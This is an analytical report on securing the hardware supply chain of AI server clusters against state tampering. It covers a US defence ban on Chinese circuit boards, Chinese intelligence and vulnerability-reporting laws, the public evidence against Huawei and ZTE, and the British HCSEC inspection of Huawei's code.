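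The ban covers such a board only if it also has a sensitive use, such as performing a mission-critical function in a product that isn't commercial, or belonging to a system for command and control, weapons or direct military missions. The ban can also cover boards in other systems that send or store information, if the contract identifies those systems as sensitive for national security. Ordinary payroll and office systems don't count as critical to military missions.

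The ban doesn't apply to very small purchases, and the department may exempt commercial products if the contractor meets security conditions. The Secretary can also waive the ban if there is no significant security concern, national security requires the purchase, and suitable boards aren't available elsewhere at a reasonable cost.

The department published an early notice of its plans on 2 July 2026. It intends to focus on where bare boards are made, according to Wiley's *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026). Such a rule might allow a board that was made in Taiwan but had its chips added in Shenzhen, even though the Shenzhen plant is where someone could most easily add a part.

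The testing plan is more useful to a private buyer. Contractors that want a waiver would have to send the boards to an approved assembler in the United States or an allied country for independent testing. If that assembler has financial ties to the contractor, a Defense Department laboratory would have to check its results. Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026) adds that the contractor and the testers would keep the test images for at least ten years. An AI developer could copy this arrangement and use the stored images to re-examine old boards if someone later discovered a new kind of implant.

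The January date may have little immediate effect, because the ban covers only contracts signed after the department issues a final rule, and the July notice comes before even a proposed rule. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, wants another 36 months after the final rule for commercial products. American board makers want no more delay. *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion piece published by RealClearDefense on 1 December, urged Congress to keep the January date. Its two writers, who have worked as advocates for the defense industrial base, said the council was complaining that the lack of a rule made compliance impossible.

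The law doesn't restrict what a commercial AI developer buys for its own cluster. A developer that sells to the military may be affected, because the ban can cover systems that another organisation runs for the Pentagon. If a contract includes the restriction, the contractor would have to impose it on suppliers at every tier, including those selling commercial products. Crowell & Moring point out that the limits of the commercial exception would depend on each contract. Such a developer may find it easier to keep its military work on separate servers than to trace every board it owns.

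The ban probably won't do much to change who makes AI server boards either. Citi estimates that it affects less than 1% of demand for Chinese boards. Alternatives are also slow to arrive. TTM, for example, announced a $130 million American plant in 2023 and expects it to reach full production in 2028.

### How far down to go

A buyer should decide how far to trace each part based on what it can do. If a part runs code or stores firmware, the buyer should trace it to its maker and factory, however cheap it is. The FCC's rule on logic-bearing components makes a similar distinction. The FCC is also asking whether to require device makers to disclose a hardware bill of materials, the list of a product's parts and their makers. Such disclosure could make tracing cheaper.

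The buyer should know which company and factory made each bare board, at least for the main board, the management module, the traffic card and the switches. Refusing every Chinese main board could delay a cluster, so independent testing is probably better value for main boards. Management modules are small and probably need far fewer layers, so more factories can make them, and a hidden connection there would help an attacker most. A buyer can reasonably insist on a non-Chinese board for that module while accepting Chinese boards elsewhere.

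Tracing capacitors and resistors to the factory is rarely worth the money. Suppose the theft of a model would cost a developer $10 billion, and replacing every capacitor made in China would cost $20 million. The replacement would have to cut the chance of theft by 0.2 percentage points to pay for itself, and a genuine capacitor can't be used to steal a model. A chip disguised as a capacitor could be, but someone at the L6 plant could swap one in no matter where the genuine parts were made, so X-raying the finished board is the better defence. For ordinary passives, the buyer can approve a few established makers, require the assembler to buy from them or their authorised distributors, and test samples from each batch.

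The buyer should also ask for the board makers' names again whenever a design changes or a large new order begins. A list from 2024 might well have left out Victory Giant, which says it led the AI board market within a year.

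## Judging a vendor by its home country's law and by its record

Once a buyer has traced its suppliers, it must decide which companies and factories to trust. It can judge each company by what its home government could make it do and by what the company has done so far. Most of the public argument about both criteria concerns Huawei and ZTE. American developers are unlikely to buy a frontier cluster from either, but governments developed their tests for distrusting a vendor in response to these two companies, and the same tests now matter for server makers.

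### What Chinese law requires of companies

China passed its first public law on intelligence work in June 2017. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know of that work. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to require organisations and citizens to "provide necessary support, assistance and cooperation".

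The law doesn't define intelligence work or list the kinds of help that an agency may demand, but its other articles give some idea of its reach. The agencies may operate abroad as well as at home. Their officers may enter restricted premises, read files, take over a company's buildings or communications equipment, and install their own equipment there. They may also ask customs to let goods through uninspected. An officer with those powers could tamper with a shipment of servers without much help from the factory's owner.

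Police can detain someone for up to fifteen days for obstructing this work, and serious obstruction is a crime. But the law also requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of people and organisations, and it lets anyone report them for abusing their powers, though the complaint goes to other officials.

Other laws add narrower duties. Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) requires telecoms, internet and logistics companies to help state security officers who are investigating espionage. The 2016 Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support. Carlsson (2025) points out in *Kinas underrättelselag* that China's security laws define national security broadly and that several apply outside its borders.

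### Reporting flaws within 48 hours

China's rule on security flaws helps its intelligence agencies without their having to make any special request. Since September 2021, companies that make network hardware or software in China have had to report any security flaw they learn of to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rule also restricts what anyone may publish before a fix is ready and whom they may tell abroad.

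In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares these reports with China's national cyber emergency centre, which gives access to the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian spy agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule may help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. That is only a correlation, since hackers can find flaws in other ways. The government does enforce the rule. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after one of the company's engineers reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to its American maintainers first.

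Suppose engineers in Shenzhen find an accidental flaw in a management controller's firmware, and the company and its customers need 60 days to write, test and install a fix. Chinese officials could then know about the flaw for about 58 days while the servers are still vulnerable. Nobody has tampered with anything, so inspecting the hardware for added chips wouldn't help. A Taiwanese or American company with a development team in China could also fall under the rule, so a buyer should ask every firmware supplier where the engineers who handle its bug reports work.

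### Does the wording matter?

In May 2018, Huawei filed a legal opinion with the FCC, which was considering whether to stop carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. Two lawyers from Zhong Lun, a large Beijing firm, argued that no Chinese law lets the government order an equipment maker to plant backdoors or spyware. In their reading, the words "in accordance with the law" and the protection for companies' rights limit the duty to assist. They also said the law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.

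Huawei then hired Clifford Chance, a London law firm, to review the opinion. Clifford Chance generally agreed with it, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. But Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that the review carried a warning not to treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law. Sinopsis also questions Zhong Lun's independence, because the firm's managing partner was deputy secretary of its Communist Party organisation.

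Other lawyers in China disagreed with Zhong Lun. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, told the Financial Times that it was "disingenuous" to point out that the law doesn't mention backdoors, because Huawei must still cooperate with intelligence work. Zhong Lun replied that the law doesn't compel "malicious activities", which would violate the privacy that China's constitution protects.

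Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, published a longer reply in March 2019. He argued that the opinion described what the statutes authorise, whereas a foreign buyer needs to know what the government can make Huawei do. A statutory limit protects a company only if a court will enforce it against the state, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. By contrast, another American scholar, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, submitted a statement largely supporting the company, according to *Huawei*, a blog post that reproduces Clarke's comments.

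Commentators also disagree about how much the 2017 law changed. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argued that it turned a duty to help defend against spies into a duty to help with spying. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, read it more narrowly in 2024. Under Article 11, intelligence agencies should collect information about threats that foreigners carry out, direct or fund. The law punishes obstruction but has no clear penalty for declining to help. Daum therefore doubted that Article 7 was meant to make companies gather intelligence.

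But he also thought the law's wording hardly mattered, because a Chinese company would struggle to refuse a direct request from the security services. The authorities control its licences, loans and contracts, and can detain its executives. Chinese law has also become more open about the Party's role. The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law puts the protection of state secrets under Party leadership. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) describes this as a further erosion of the legal line between Party and state.

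For a buyer, Clarke and Daum have the stronger argument. Huawei would be no better able to refuse Chinese officials' demands if China repealed Article 7. The article shows what Beijing expects, but a buyer learns more by finding out which of a company's people and assets Chinese officials can reach.

### Taiwanese factories in China and Chinese factories abroad

The duty to assist covers a Taiwanese company's mainland subsidiary. In practice, China cannot enforce it against the parent company in Taipei, although Beijing claims Taiwan's people as its own citizens. Even an American company's factory in China is exposed. NCSC (2023), a US counterintelligence bulletin, warned that China's laws may compel the Chinese employees of American firms to assist its intelligence services.

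Chinese officials can also put pressure on Taiwanese staff. In October 2024 Taiwan's government revealed that police in Zhengzhou, where Foxconn has its largest iPhone plant, had detained four of the company's Taiwanese employees on a charge similar to breach of trust. The Taiwanese authorities said that Foxconn had reported no loss, and they suspected that corrupt security officials were behind the case. Nothing suggests that the case involved tampering, but it shows that a Taiwanese owner may be able to do little for its employees in China.

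A Chinese company's foreign factory is harder to classify. Mannheimer Swartling, a Swedish law firm, concluded in 2019 that China's intelligence law applies to all Chinese citizens and could apply to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. The conclusion is tentative because it rests on a literal reading of an English translation. In practice, Chinese officials have as little leverage over Mexican technicians at a Chinese company's plant as over those at a Taiwanese company's plant. But that may make little difference if engineers in China write and sign the firmware.

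| Company and plant | Can Chinese officials compel the plant's staff? | Can they compel the people who sign the firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, plant in China | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese company, plant in Mexico | Only indirectly | Yes, if they work in China |
| Taiwanese company, plant in China | Yes | Only if they work in China |
| Taiwanese company, plant in Mexico | Only indirectly | Only if they work in China |

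A hyperscaler that writes and signs its own firmware reduces its exposure in all four cases, but someone at the plant could still add a chip.

### How American law compares

American agencies can also compel companies to help them in secret. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, they have been able to order communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress extended this power to cover many companies that merely have access to equipment carrying or storing communications. The FBI can also send companies letters that demand customer records and forbid the recipients to tell anyone.

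The American government has also gone beyond compulsion. It has intercepted equipment on its way to foreign customers to install implants. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and sold rigged machines to governments around the world. The Washington Post and its German and Swiss partners revealed the full story in 2020. Crypto AG is among the best-documented cases of state-directed tampering by a vendor, and a buyer who considered only Swiss law would have approved it.

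The United States and China differ in what happens when a company refuses a government demand. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the protections on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused publicly and fought the order in court, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way into the phone. Yahoo challenged a surveillance order before a secret court in 2007 and lost, and it faced fines starting at $250,000 a day if it didn't comply. American companies don't always win, but they can make the government justify its demands to a judge it can't fire. There is no well-known example of a Chinese company challenging an intelligence request in court.

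The US government has similar powers, but that gives an American developer no reason to accept a Chinese vendor, because the developer's main worry is that China will steal its model. A company in Brazil or India might reasonably distrust both American and Chinese vendors.

### What the evidence on Huawei and ZTE can show

People often confuse four accusations against these companies. The first is that a vendor could spy on or disrupt its customers. The second is that its products have security flaws that anyone might exploit. The third is that it has committed offences such as fraud or theft. The fourth is state-directed tampering, in which a government uses the vendor, or people inside it, to alter products against a customer. Only evidence of the fourth shows that the harm a vendor ban is meant to prevent has already happened.

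In 2012, after a year's investigation, the US House Intelligence Committee recommended keeping Huawei and ZTE out of government systems and urged private companies to look for other vendors. In its report, the committee mostly argued that neither company had fully answered questions about its ties to the Chinese state, and that Chinese law appeared to oblige both to cooperate if Beijing wanted to use their systems maliciously. The public version did not establish that either had cooperated in this way, though the report also had a classified annex. Huawei dismissed the report as rumour and speculation. ZTE replied that the committee should investigate every company making equipment in China, including Western ones.

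Documents that Edward Snowden leaked, which The New York Times and Der Spiegel described in 2014, show that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's headquarters, partly to find links between the company and the Chinese military. The published documents don't show whether the agency found any.

### Access that a vendor could abuse

In February 2020, American officials told The Wall Street Journal that since 2009 Huawei had been able to secretly enter mobile networks through the interfaces that carriers provide for police wiretaps. Equipment makers build these interfaces, but only the carrier is supposed to control them. The officials did not publish their evidence or say that they had seen Huawei use the access. Huawei denied having this access and said that only carriers ran the interfaces.

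A Dutch case shows how a customer can create the same problem. In 2010 the consultancy Capgemini examined the mobile network of KPN, which had hired Huawei to help maintain it. According to Capgemini's confidential report, which the newspaper de Volkskrant revealed in 2021, Huawei staff, including some in China, could have listened to any of KPN's 6.5 million mobile customers and seen which numbers the police were tapping. KPN said that it had never found Huawei taking customer data and that no supplier had uncontrolled access to its network. Huawei denied wrongdoing, and nobody has shown publicly that it listened to a call. But any maker could abuse a maintenance account as broad as the one Capgemini described, so a cluster's owner should limit what its vendors' technicians can do and record what they do.

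In another case of possible access, small rural carriers in the United States had put Huawei equipment on towers close to nuclear missile silos. CNN reported in 2022 that an FBI investigation had found the equipment could capture and disrupt restricted military communications, including those used to control nuclear weapons. CNN's sources did not establish whether it had ever sent such data to China. Huawei said its equipment could not operate on the military's frequencies. If the FBI was right, removing the equipment made sense even without evidence of misuse, because the damage from a single use in a war could be enormous.

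### Flaws that look like backdoors

In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found "hidden backdoors" in Huawei equipment in Italy between 2009 and 2011. The best-known example was Telnet on home internet routers. Telnet is an old and insecure way to log in to a device remotely. Vodafone asked Huawei to remove it, and Huawei said it had, but Vodafone's testers found it again. Huawei then said it needed Telnet to set up and test the routers.

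Vodafone disputed Bloomberg's description. It said that many companies used Telnet for diagnostics, that nobody could have reached the service from the internet, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access. Huawei called the problems mistakes and said it had fixed them. The public facts support a charge of poor security. Huawei also said it had removed a service when it hadn't, which is troubling in itself. But these facts don't show a plan to spy, since Western companies have also left forgotten login services and fixed passwords in their products.

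ZTE had a similar problem in 2012, when researchers found a hidden program on one of its Android phones that gave full control to anyone who knew a fixed password. ZTE confirmed the flaw and issued a fix. British inspectors later found serious defects in Huawei's software but did not blame the Chinese state for them.

A buyer gains little by arguing about whether such a flaw was deliberate, because an intruder can use it either way and the buyer can reject a product for poor security whatever the maker's nationality.

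### Lawbreaking, and the verdict of November 2026

ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to breaking American sanctions on Iran and agreed to pay $892 million. The Global Legal Post's *Chinese telecom giant ZTE pleads guilty to Iran sanction violations* quotes the US attorney general as saying that ZTE also lied to federal investigators and deceived its own lawyers. Fortune (2017) reported that the deal included three years of probation, an outside monitor, and a suspended ban on buying American goods. A year later the US Commerce Department activated the ban because ZTE had falsely claimed to have punished the employees involved. ZTE called this unfair, stopped most of its operations within weeks, and then settled, agreeing to a second fine of $1 billion and a new monitor.

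Huawei's criminal case took much longer. Prosecutors announced charges in early 2019, later expanded them to 16 counts, and streamlined them before trial. The trial began in Brooklyn in September 2026, and on 24 November the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice, as The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports.

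Prosecutors showed that Huawei hid its control of Skycom, a company it used to do business in Iran, and lied to banks about it. Its equipment and services helped the Iranian government monitor and censor the internet. In the trade-secret part of the case, a Huawei employee had carried part of T-Mobile's phone-testing robot out of a laboratory in a backpack. Huawei engineers had also copied source code from Cisco's routers and called the company "ocsic", according to Business Standard's *Huawei convicted in US of aiding Iran, bank fraud and stealing tech secrets*. The jury also convicted three Huawei subsidiaries, two of them American.

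Huawei's lawyers said that prosecutors had built a conspiracy out of isolated misconduct by a few of its more than 200,000 employees, and that the company had recalled the routers containing Cisco's code. A Huawei lawyer also said it had promptly fired a worker who photographed a rival's product at a trade show (Boston 25 News, *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York*). *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the remaining charges are "equally without legal or factual merit". Huawei plans to appeal, and the judge will sentence it on 14 September 2027. A second American criminal case against Huawei, over the T-Mobile robot, began in Seattle in 2019.

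Huawei also said that no court had ever found it liable for *wilful* misappropriation or ordered it to pay damages for taking trade secrets. That careful wording leaves out two jury findings of misappropriation. In 2017, a Seattle jury found that Huawei had misappropriated T-Mobile's secrets, but not wilfully, and awarded damages only for breach of contract. In 2019, a Texas jury found that it had misappropriated technology from Cnex, a chip start-up, but awarded nothing, according to Evertiq's *Federal Court* (2019).

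None of the Brooklyn convictions was for altering equipment to spy on a customer. The judge told prospective jurors that China and the Communist Party were not on trial (Lee 2026, *VERDICTS*). US prosecutors have also accused two Chinese intelligence officers of offering a US law enforcement official $61,000 in Bitcoin for inside information about the case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei convicted of money laundering, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and fraud*. If the allegation is true, it shows that the state was protecting Huawei, but not that Huawei was working for the state.

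The convictions still matter to hardware buyers. Buyers learn much of what they know about a server from its maker, including where the parts came from, who can sign the firmware and which flaws engineers have found. A company that lied to its banks about who owned a subsidiary could lie about these things too. Buyers should give such a company's written promises little weight and rely on what they can check themselves.

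### The closest cases to state-directed tampering

In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for and built the headquarters, and Huawei supplied much of the computer system. The reporters relied on unnamed sources inside the organisation. China called the story absurd, and the African Union's leadership also denied it, though it had reason to avoid offending a major donor.

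Huawei said that if data had leaked, the leak had not come from its technology. Nobody has publicly shown which machine sent the data or who set it up. A dishonest installer or a hacker could have done it. In 2020 Reuters reported on an internal memo about suspected Chinese hackers who had stolen footage from the building's security cameras, which shows that spies had other ways in. The case supports suspicion of Chinese espionage much more strongly than it supports an accusation against Huawei.

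The most serious allegation comes from Australia. Bloomberg reported in December 2021 that Australian intelligence had found a sophisticated intrusion in 2012 that began with a software update from Huawei. Malicious code in the update made an Australian carrier's equipment record the data passing through it and send copies to China. The code deleted itself after a few days. Australian officials believed that Chinese spies had recruited or planted technicians who maintained the equipment for Huawei. Bloomberg found no evidence that the company's leaders knew.

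Several former officials described the case to Bloomberg. One of them, Mike Rogers, who had chaired the House committee during its Huawei investigation, spoke on the record. Neither government has published the code or a technical report. Australian carriers said they knew of no such attack, and Huawei said that nobody could assess the claim without technical evidence. Huawei's complaint is fair, but the lack of published evidence doesn't show that the claim is false, because intelligence agencies often keep such evidence secret to protect their sources.

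If the account is accurate, a state directed the tampering and the vendor may have been deceived. The attackers needed a few technicians with permission to install updates, and an intelligence agency could also try to find such technicians at a Taiwanese or American company. A ban on Huawei would have stopped this attack, but so might a rule requiring the customer to test each update and a second person to approve it before anyone installs it.

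### Banning a vendor without proof of misuse

The public record contains plenty of lawbreaking and poor security, several credible claims of capability, and one serious but unproven account of tampering through Huawei. Governments that ban the company mostly argue that they don't need more evidence, because a hostile state can put pressure on Huawei, Huawei can reach into its customers' equipment, and customers would probably not notice a well-hidden change. Proof may come only after someone has stolen a model or shut down a cluster.

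A clean record is also limited evidence that a vendor is safe. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that Huawei has tampered with equipment for the state at least once, and a 40% chance that proof would be public by now if it had. Without such proof, the buyer's estimate should fall to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7), or about 20%. These figures are invented, but most plausible ones would also leave some suspicion. Even a vendor that has never tampered with equipment could receive its first order to do so during a crisis over Taiwan.

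Critics object that many vendors would fail this test, as ZTE's reply to the House committee implied. Every company that can send signed updates has the capability to tamper. Dell, Apple and Foxconn all have people or suppliers that Beijing can pressure. Other countries could use the same reasoning to exclude Cisco and NVIDIA. A suspected company also has little chance to clear its name under this test. Kaspersky moved much of its customers' data processing from Russia to Switzerland, but the US Commerce Department banned its software in 2024 because Moscow could still pressure the company.

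The objection is strong against a yes-or-no test, but weaker if the buyer asks how much leverage the state has and how much capability there is to tamper. Huawei's owners, executives, main laboratories and firmware engineers are nearly all in China, so the Chinese state could pressure everyone whose consent it needed. Hon Hai, Foxconn's parent, has its headquarters and top managers in Taiwan, and its customers can inspect its plants or replace its firmware. Hon Hai's Shanghai-listed subsidiary is much closer to Huawei's position.

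A buyer can apply the same questions to each product. A tray that Foxconn assembles in Mexico, with firmware that the customer wrote and signed, may pass. The same tray with firmware from a team in Shenzhen may fail, or pass only for work that doesn't touch the model's weights. The buyer should write down the standard before looking at the vendors' names and prices, and apply it as strictly to suppliers it depends on as to those it can easily do without.

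## Inspecting a distrusted vendor: the British Huawei centre

A buyer who doubts a vendor can also inspect its products, as Britain did with Huawei for more than a decade. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Its staff searched Huawei's products for security flaws and reported them to British officials and phone companies. Their published results show how much inspection can do about a distrusted vendor.

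### Who paid and who inspected

Huawei funded the centre, but independent security experts staffed it, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to this "self-policing arrangement" in a 2013 report quoted in Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. It wanted employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to do the work. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, led to a compromise in which the staff stayed outside GCHQ but an Oversight Board began to supervise them in early 2014.

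The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, later chaired the Board. (The American agency with the same initials is unrelated.) A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and officials and phone companies also had seats. The members tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ could settle any dispute. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior managers, and the NCSC decided which products mattered to national security.

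At the end of 2019 the centre had 39 staff, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). They needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and recruits worked under escort until they got it. They read Huawei's source code and tested its equipment in replicas of the phone companies' networks. They evaluated 42 products that year, and the NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

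The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked annually whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre. It found no major problems, though it didn't judge the technical work. Huawei still had ways to slow the centre down. In 2020 it delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, and an unspecified "contractual matter" limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. The Oversight Board found that the late deliveries had done no harm, but it insisted that no contract should restrict the NCSC's choice.

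### Proving that the inspected code is the code that runs

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Source code is much easier to read, so inspectors want to see it. But a dishonest vendor could show them clean source code and ship a binary compiled from different code.

Inspectors can close this gap in four steps:

1. The vendor hands over all the source code, along with the compiler, scripts and settings it used.
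2. The inspectors build the binary themselves, on their own computers.
3. They compare it with the binary that the vendor released and account for every difference.
4. They check that the customer's equipment runs that release.

A build is repeatable if the same source code and tools produce the same binary each time. The centre used a slightly looser test called binary equivalence. The centre's binary could differ from Huawei's, but the inspectors had to be able to explain any differences, such as a harmless change in a date stamp.

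Even a perfect match doesn't show that the code is well written or secure. The vendor could also tamper with the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a backdoor found nowhere in the source code. If inspectors build with the vendor's altered compiler, their binary will contain the same backdoor and match the vendor's.

The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011. The attempt failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British phone companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code and build tools in December 2016, and apparently began supplying the full code in 2017.

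Huawei's build process then hindered inspection. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes build computers cluttered with old source code and files from earlier builds. Some compilers were long out of support and could produce different binaries from the same code. Components with the same version number had significant differences, and some product updates brought back older versions of components. If two builds that nobody has tampered with differ in thousands of unexplained places, inspectors can't pick out a difference that someone planted.

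By 2018 the centre had managed a repeatable build of one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British company could use that version because it wasn't compatible with the rest of their networks. The centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019. Huawei promised to extend this to every official release of the carrier products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted this would last, because Huawei was treating it as a special project for Britain rather than a normal part of making software.

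This history makes the Board's early confidence look misplaced. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* advised the government that risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated", even though the centre could not then show that the code it read was the code in the network.

### Old code and unsafe functions

The Board gave a less favourable assessment in 2018. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, offers "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks. The Board repeated that phrase in 2019 and 2020.

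Its 2019 report explains why. The centre compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment that links phones to the network. It looked at OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts data and often handles traffic from strangers, so its users need to keep it up to date. The older version had 70 full copies of OpenSSL from four different releases, as well as 304 partial copies. Huawei had cut these to six full copies and 17 partial ones in the newer version, which still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

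The inspectors also counted unsafe memory functions. When a program copies data into a fixed space in memory, a safe function checks that the data will fit. An unsafe one may write past the end of the space, which can let an attacker take control. On one circuit board that handled outside traffic, about 1,200 of roughly 9,600 direct calls used unsafe functions, which Huawei's own rules prohibited. In places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function to run the unsafe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some programmers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

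Many products also ran an ageing operating system from another company. Its programs all shared one memory space, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest. Normal support for the system was due to end in 2020, years before the products would go out of use. Repairs began 18 months after the NCSC raised the problem.

The worst flaws were found in 2019 in fixed broadband equipment. An attacker could reach them from the customer's side of the network. They were probably the case "of national significance" in which the centre withheld full details from Huawei while Britain protected itself. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but the fix included a command that switched off other protections. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain.

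None of this was evidence of tampering. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that they came from Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) claimed that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. The report doesn't support that claim because, although the inspectors had found no backdoor, they couldn't reliably show that the code they had searched was the code in use.

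The reports also can't show how Huawei compared with its rivals, because the NCSC had no similar arrangement with any other vendor. If 39 skilled people had been given full access to Ericsson's or Nokia's source code, they might have found embarrassing flaws there too.

### The $2 billion repair programme

Huawei accepted the criticism in 2018 and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving how it made software. The Board called this a budget for "as yet unspecified activities" and asked for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. Huawei's response in October 2018 mostly described its existing processes. The NCSC and the phone companies rejected it, and a second attempt a few weeks later was little better.

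Huawei was much better at fixing problems that someone had pointed out. By the end of 2020 it had dealt with every vulnerability that the centre reported that year. It and the phone companies had also updated or replaced 52% of the circuit boards with the old operating system, and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% to do. But new inspections kept finding the same sorts of mistakes. The broadband product with the worst flaws had already been through the improvement programme. In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported "no overall improvement" in software quality during the previous year.

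### Why Britain changed its mind in 2020

Despite these findings, the government decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply a limited share of the less sensitive parts of new networks. In its advice, the NCSC (2020) set limits on vendors it considered high risk and required each to have a security plan that the NCSC had designed. Only Huawei had such a plan, and that plan depended on the centre. The NCSC thought it understood Huawei's faults well enough for phone companies to work around them.

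American sanctions undermined that plan. The US had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which restricted the company's access to American technology. Huawei coped by using parts it had stockpiled and chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. The NCSC thought the centre could handle those changes.

On 15 May 2020 the US closed that workaround by requiring factories anywhere in the world to get an American licence before using controlled American technology to make Huawei's own chip designs. Nearly all advanced chip factories used such technology. The NCSC saw four possible outcomes. Huawei could break the rule, which it said it would not do, or the US could relent, which looked unlikely. Huawei could also redesign its products around other companies' general-purpose chips. The NCSC considered this "fraught with risk" and had little confidence in it because of Huawei's engineering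 record.

The last possibility was for Huawei and its partners to make chips without American technology, which would normally take decades. If they did it quickly, they would rely on new and untested design tools, and the centre would have to inspect those as well as the products. The NCSC doubted that the centre could hire enough people, or that even a much bigger one could vouch for the results. The sanctions might also stop Huawei from sending products and designs to Banbury, because the centre belonged to a company on the Entity List.

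The NCSC changed its advice on 14 July. The National Security Council, chaired by the prime minister, decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Oversight Board had no part in the decision. Ministers were also under heavy pressure from Washington and their own MPs, so the technical argument may not fully explain the decision. The argument is still coherent, because the old arrangement could fail without anyone finding a backdoor. The centre's knowledge of existing products was little help in assessing products that Huawei had yet to redesign.

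The NCSC made an exception for fibre broadband equipment. Nokia was the only other major supplier, and the NCSC judged that depending on one company was riskier than using Huawei for a little longer. It also kept existing equipment under inspection.

In November 2020 the centre moved into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which was not on the Entity List. Huawei said the centre would continue in the same way through 2021. The NCSC expected phone companies to submit far fewer new products. Little about the centre's work has become public since the Board's report of June 2021.

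### What would be different for an AI server

The British inspectors were good at finding bad engineering. They found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase partly to their improving skills, which suggests that they had missed some flaws in earlier years. Messy code helps a saboteur because inspectors can miss a deliberate flaw among the accidental ones, particularly if it looks like an ordinary mistake. For example, if a product has 200 serious flaws and inspectors find 80% of them, 40 remain.

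An AI server is harder to inspect in some ways because many companies write its firmware. The management controller, network adapters, drives, GPUs and power supplies each have their own firmware. Suppose a server has 30 firmware images, each updated four times a year. Inspectors would have to check 120 releases a year, nearly three times as many as the 42 products that the British centre evaluated in 2019. Most releases would be far smaller than the software for a base station, though, and checking a release once covers every identical part in the cluster.

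Getting the source code would probably be a bigger obstacle than cost. If 40 inspectors cost $250,000 each a year, the total is $10 million a year, or 0.2% of the price of a $5 billion cluster. Huawei handed over its code because it wanted to keep selling in Britain, and even then took years to provide all of it. A hyperscaler might persuade a maker of network adapters to do the same, but a smaller developer probably couldn't unless it joined with others to run a shared centre. The NCSC warned that Britain's arrangement could not simply be "transplanted" to another country, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*.

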